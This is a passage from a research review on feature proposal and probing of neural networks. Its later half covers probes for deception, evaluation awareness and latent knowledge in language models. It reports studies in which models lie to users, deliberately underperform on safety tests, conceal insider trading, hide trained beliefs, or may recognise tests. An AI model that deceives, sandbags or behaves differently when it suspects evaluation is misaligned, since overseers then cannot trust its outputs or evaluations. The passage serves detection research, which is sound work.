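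| Work | Who proposed or judged features | Does it examine a trained network's activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Bernstein | Online workers | No, it builds a classifier |
| Park and colleagues | 100 people acting as experts | No, it collects knowledge for model builders |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16 non-specialists | No, it labels images |
| *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* | One psychiatrist, and simulated users | No, it builds a model |
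| Brown and colleagues | A program, with no expert to choose | No, it builds a model |
| Jin and colleagues | Experts who helped to design the scores | Only through some of the methods it scores |
| *Retrieval is Enough* | An AI agent | Yes |
| *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* | The researchers | Yes |

No published study appears to have run the complete loop on a trained network. Abdelwahab and colleagues came close in their work on ambition and envy, but their annotators were students, and they finished revising their definitions before they had probe results that could have shown where the definitions failed. In 2026, Fazl Barez proposed a more ambitious system in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. A doctor would ask why a model made a diagnosis, receive an explanation based on the model's internal features, and point out a mistaken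 assumption. An AI agent would then find the relevant part of the network and change it permanently. Barez describes this as a research agenda and not a finished system.

### Experts find what they expect

A chess player asked for features will probably suggest outposts, open files and king safety, because chess books cover them. If probes then detect all of them, the network may seem to think like a chess player, even if it relies mostly on features that nobody suggested. The rankings in Flock show that people's sense of what matters can be far from what the data support. Those rankings came from online workers, and experts may be better judges, but researchers should check whether they are.

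As a precaution, researchers can add control features that the expert considers irrelevant but that are about as common and as complex as the proposed ones. Pálsson and Björnsson, for example, used whether a position has exactly five pawns on dark squares as a control. If probes detect the control features just as well as the expert's, high scores on the expert's features don't show that the network represents human ideas better than others. Researchers can also mix in proposals from other sources, such as units from a sparse autoencoder or suggestions from a language model, and have the expert judge them all without knowing where each came from.

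### Language models as proposers

Language models can propose features much faster than experts, but their first suggestions are often obvious. *AUTOCT* (2025) has a model act as a biomedical expert and suggest features that might predict whether a clinical trial succeeds. It notes that suggestions based only on a task description tend to be generic, so it also shows the model individual trials with known outcomes and asks what contributed to each outcome, which is much like asking an expert about cases instead of definitions.

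In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) let a model revise the features it suggested. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote ten yes-or-no features and labelled each example with them, and a simple classifier used the labels to predict the answer. The model then saw which examples the classifier got wrong and which features had helped, and wrote a new set. This continued for 15 rounds. When the task was to sort online comments by emotion, the model replaced "Presence of exclamation marks", which fitted several emotions, with a feature about concrete threats, which pointed to anger.

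Revision raised test accuracy from 34.7% to 41.0% for emotions and from 65.3% to 69.0% for credit risk. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.3% for news topics, where the first features were already adequate. The smaller changes could be due to chance, even though the results are averages over three test sets, because each set had only about 100 examples.

The credit results resemble those from Flock. When the same model predicted credit risk directly, it classified most applicants as risky and was right only 50.7% of the time, but a classifier using the features it proposed did much better. A person or model that judges poorly can therefore still propose useful features.

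It is less clear how language models compare with experts. *Applications of Large Language Model Reasoning in Feature Generation* (2025), a review, reports that people and models working together often produce better features than either alone. But Butler and colleagues had no features from credit specialists for comparison, and none of these studies asked experts and a model to propose features for the same probed network. A fair test would collect the same number of proposals from each, label them to the same standard, and count how many the network represents and how many add something the other source missed. Language models trained on chess books should do well on textbook features. Experts seem more likely to have an advantage on ideas that players use but rarely write down, although those are also the hardest to turn into labels.

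### When revision fits the definition to the probe

Every revision that uses the probe's errors brings the definition closer to what the probe already detects. Some of this change is legitimate, because the earlier definition didn't say what the expert meant. But the probe's score can rise even if every correction is right.

Suppose the rule and the probe each mislabel 100 of 1,000 positions, and 30 of the mistakes are the same. They disagree on 140 positions, so the probe's measured accuracy is 86%. The expert reviews all 140 and corrects the 70 wrong labels. The probe now disagrees with the labels on only 70 positions, which raises its measured accuracy to 93%, but its true accuracy is still 90%. The 30 shared mistakes remain because nobody checked the positions where the rule and the probe agreed. This is why the chess player in the worked example also judged a random sample of agreements.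 Here, about 3.5% of the agreements are wrong, so checking 100 of them would turn up three or four mistakes.

Choosing the best-scoring of many versions of a definition also inflates the score. Suppose an analyst tries 20 wordings, the probe's true accuracy is 80% for each, and each wording is tested on a separate set of 100 positions. The standard error of each score is 4 points, and the best of the 20 scores will be about 87% on average. The inflation is smaller if all the versions are tested on the same positions, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

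The results from Butler and colleagues fit this pattern. For emotions, the first accepted revision raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on the examples used to choose it, but the final features gained only 6.3 points on the test sets. HEPHA has a similar risk because it shows users each rule's accuracy on a small set of held-out images after every round. One participant described checking these figures each time to decide what to improve. This feedback helps people write better rules, but the images can no longer serve as an independent test.

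The remedy is to settle the definition, layer and type of probe before anyone looks at the final test inputs, and to use those inputs only once. If the expert changes the definition after seeing the result, the next test needs new inputs.

Researchers also need to allow for the number of features they tried. If 40 useless features each have a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which studies what makes language models prefer one name or number to another, started from known features and added others with the help of suggestions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It applied this correction for 183 comparisons, which lowered the threshold from 0.05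 to about 0.0003. For a probing loop, the count should include every feature and version tried on the test data, including those that the expert and analyst later dropped.

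## Features that experts cannot label reliably either

A strong chess player can tell from the board whether a knight is on an outpost, even when the rule and the probe are both wrong. For some of the features that matter most in AI safety, no one can make this kind of judgment. Researchers want to know whether a language model intends to deceive, whether it believes it is in a test, and whether a claim beyond human knowledge is true, but they can't settle any of these questions by reading what the model wrote.

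### Why the text is not enough

Suppose a model writes that a medicine is safe for children when it isn't. The model may have learned the correct fact and be deceiving the user, it may have learned the wrong fact, or it may be writing lines for a careless doctor in a story. The sentence can be identical in all three cases, so a pharmacist can label it false but can't tell whether it is a lie, a mistake or role-play.

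The same problem occurs in real data. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models, includes replies in which a model reports whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) selected 190 replies from Llama-3.3-70B that all read "I do not know the answer." A reply counted as a lie if the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, which made 78 of them lies and 112 honest. Someone who saw only the replies could do no better than call them all honest, which would be right 59% of the time.

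Intent is even harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so labelling it requires knowing both beliefs and goals. They give the example of a dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Finding out would require seeing whether the dog behaves differently when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a single reply from a language model is not enough to establish whether the model intended to deceive.

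Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Researchers know which prompts come from tests, but not which ones the model classifies as tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking the model "Does this look like a test?" may introduce the idea.

### Fixing the label in advance

Researchers can avoid judging replies by constructing the situation so that they know the label beforehand. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers did this for deception in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

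1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Feed it to the model twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Discard the activations for the last five tokens (words or parts of words), so that the probe can't use the truth or falsehood of the finished statement.
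4. Fit a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received.

These labels take no effort to produce and contain no mistakes, but they only label the instruction. The probe has to be tested on other scenarios to find out whether it also detects an intention to deceive. The original probe had AUCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in a safety test. Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

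Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten data sets. Its AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. The definition of the feature therefore depends largely on how the instructions are worded.

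Choosing the best wording for each data set raised the average AUC to 0.797, but this choice used the test results. A single wording chosen using separate examples reached only 0.721. Probes trained on part of each data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore separated honest from deceptive replies within each set, though these probes may have relied on quirks of that set.

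A stricter rule also depends on the model's behavior. In the Liars' Bench data that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses for training, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This rule excludes most honest mistakes but not role-play.

Nguyen and colleagues took a similar approach to evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B. Their preferred probe used pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated, with the answer filled in as "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two answers. On a separate collection of prompts from tests and ordinary use, the probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count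 of special characters. This comparison slightly favors the probe, because the researchers used the same collection to choose the best of 80 layers.

They then applied the probe to prompts from four sets of deception tests. It classed 100% of the insider-trading prompts and 94.2% of the underperformance prompts as test-like, but only 37% of the prompts in a set of short, realistic situations. If the probe detects whether the model represents a prompt as a test, the model may have identified as tests some of the scenarios that researchers use to evaluate deception probes.

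### When two labels always agree

A constructed situation can determine several labels at once, and the probe may learn any of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true value, t, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the answer the game requires, a, always equals t, so training a probe for a would produce the same probe.

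With rivals, a = 1 − t. Swapping the positive and negative labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so for any fixed probe

AUC for t + AUC for a = 1

Jayabahu tested this on versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned, through rewards, to lie to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true value. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. Even so, the activations still contained the true value, and the first probe scored low because of the choice of training cases.

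Evaluation awareness has the same weakness, because test prompts often look different from ordinary ones. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format by having a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, for example with multiple-choice answers. The study also used the opening lines of dialogues from another data set as test prompts in a casual format. The table shows how often each probe classed a prompt as a test.

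| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmarks and ordinary chats | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format. The second is harder to interpret because its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, which it may have learned to recognise. The opening line of a dialogue is also a weak example of a test. Nguyen and colleagues trained their probe differently, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but their probe misclassified some ordinary requests that looked like benchmark maths problems.

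Even a probe that correctly separates tests from ordinary use may not show what the model believes. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) therefore uses "evaluation awareness" only for information that distinguishes the two contexts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probe scores with what six models wrote. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. Every probe had an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer, but its scores never correlated above 0.19 with signs of awareness in the replies. In four of the six models, random directions did at least as well.

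Part of the reason is that the models rarely mentioned a test. Another language model, acting as judge, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. If 6% of replies mention a test, even a probe that ranks them all above the rest has a rank correlation of only about 0.41. A model may also believe it is in a test without mentioning it, so its replies can't serve as true labels for the probe.

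### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers can't label a claim in advance if no one knows whether it is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replace labels with a logical constraint. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". One of them must be true, but the method doesn't require researchers to know which.

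The researchers first subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could satisfy the constraint by detecting the last word. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one. The second term rewards confidence, because without it the probe could output 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

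Across five models and ten data sets, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with wrongly answered questions. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but contrast-consistent search still got 83.8% right using that model's activations, which therefore contained better answers than the model gave.

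The loss doesn't show which end of the direction means "true". If p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to find the more accurate reading, and scored that one.

The method may also find a feature other than truth, because any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair can bring the loss to zero. For example, if each question comes with a user's guess, "agrees with the user" satisfies the constraint as well as "is true" does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, but the next most prominent difference is not necessarily the model's knowledge.

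The constraint also needs questions with two clear, mutually exclusive answers. "Is 22 + 59 equal to 237?" qualifies, but "Is this treatment worthwhile?" may not, and the loss would still push the probe to choose one. Researchers can check the method only on questions whose answers they know, and must then assume that the direction works the same way on the others. This assumption can be wrong. Ying and colleagues' truth probes failed when a model changed its answer to agree with the user.

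### Whether constructed cases resemble natural ones

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers have no examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence. They describe three cases in which the usual labels are doubtful.

In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, contrary to the facts in the prompt. It also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

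In the second case, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed, in which case the false statement was sincere. In the third, a user told Gemma 3 that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then said the error was deliberate. A rule that treats deliberately wrong answers as deception would label this reply deceptive, even though Gemma had told the user that the answer was wrong.

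Mistakes like these can lower a probe's score, and because they follow a pattern, they can also lead a probe to detect the wrong feature. If most of the examples labeled "deceptive" are role-play and the honest ones aren't, a probe that detects role-play will score well. This may be why Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

Smith and colleagues argue that without labelled natural cases to test on, nobody can find out whether probes trained on simple cases will fail on natural ones. They don't claim that the probes will fail.

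### Attempts to get better labels

One reply to this objection is to look for a simpler feature. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its goal, and sets out criteria for belief. One is that the model predicts a set of training texts well that it could predict well only if it had absorbed the fact. Smith and colleagues had already considered this target. They agree that such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but argue that role-play and changed beliefs make them hard to label too.

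Researchers can also study deception without telling the model to deceive. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes five environments in which a model can gain by misleading others, for example by giving bad advice or withholding information. A program with access to the full state of each environment labels the model's actions. This produced 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive runs per model. The probe can no longer rely on an instruction to deceive, but the labels record only what the model did, not why, so they don't answer the question about the whining dog.

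Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether probes in Llama-3.1-70B transfer between prompts that told the model to deceive and prompts that only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the uninstructed cases had an AUC of 0.999 on the instructed ones, and the best probe trained on the instructed cases had an AUC of 0.918 on the uninstructed ones. In this model, then, labels fixed by instructions were also useful for uninstructed deception.

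The transfer was much worse for distinguishing types of deception. Probes trained on instructed cases identified only 16.4% of uninstructed fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. The uninstructed cases were still artificial, because a language model wrote the scenarios. Another language model labelled the replies. On 120 replies that Luikham labelled by hand, the model's labels matched Luikham's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

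Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to verify that models that seemed to lie believed the opposite of what they said. They found little evidence of this in seven existing families of "model organisms", which are models trained to have a hidden fault so that researchers can study it. A low probe score on such a model could mean that the probe failed or that there was no lie to detect.

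They therefore trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, and it uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French. When asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Because the belief also affects translation, which is unrelated to the denial, it is less likely that the model has only learned to deny the belief.

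The researchers tested two probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities. When prompts told the original models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies) was 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained liars it was 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. They acknowledge that this is circular, since verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Smith and colleagues add that labels based on written reasoning treat a deceptive reply as honest if the model doesn't write down the deception.

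Al Zami and colleagues returned to the replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They wanted to find a direction for knowledge without using any of the model's own lies, so they used 120 questions written by another language model, Claude Opus. The model under study could answer 60, and the other 60 asked for things nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put the same denials after every question and took the difference between the two groups' average activations.

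On the 190 identical replies from Llama, this direction had an AUC of 0.793. About 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733, so the result is better than chance but not by much. Three directions based on honest and deceptive role-play scored 0.71 to 0.72, which is within the random range. Across all the replies about hazardous questions, checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916, so a probe could have done well there without detecting lies.

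The knowledge direction also scored above the random range on Mistral's replies (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly above it on Qwen's. It did not exceed the range on Gemma's, though that test had only 34 lies. Even when the replies were identical, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly detect a difference between the questions instead of what the model knows.
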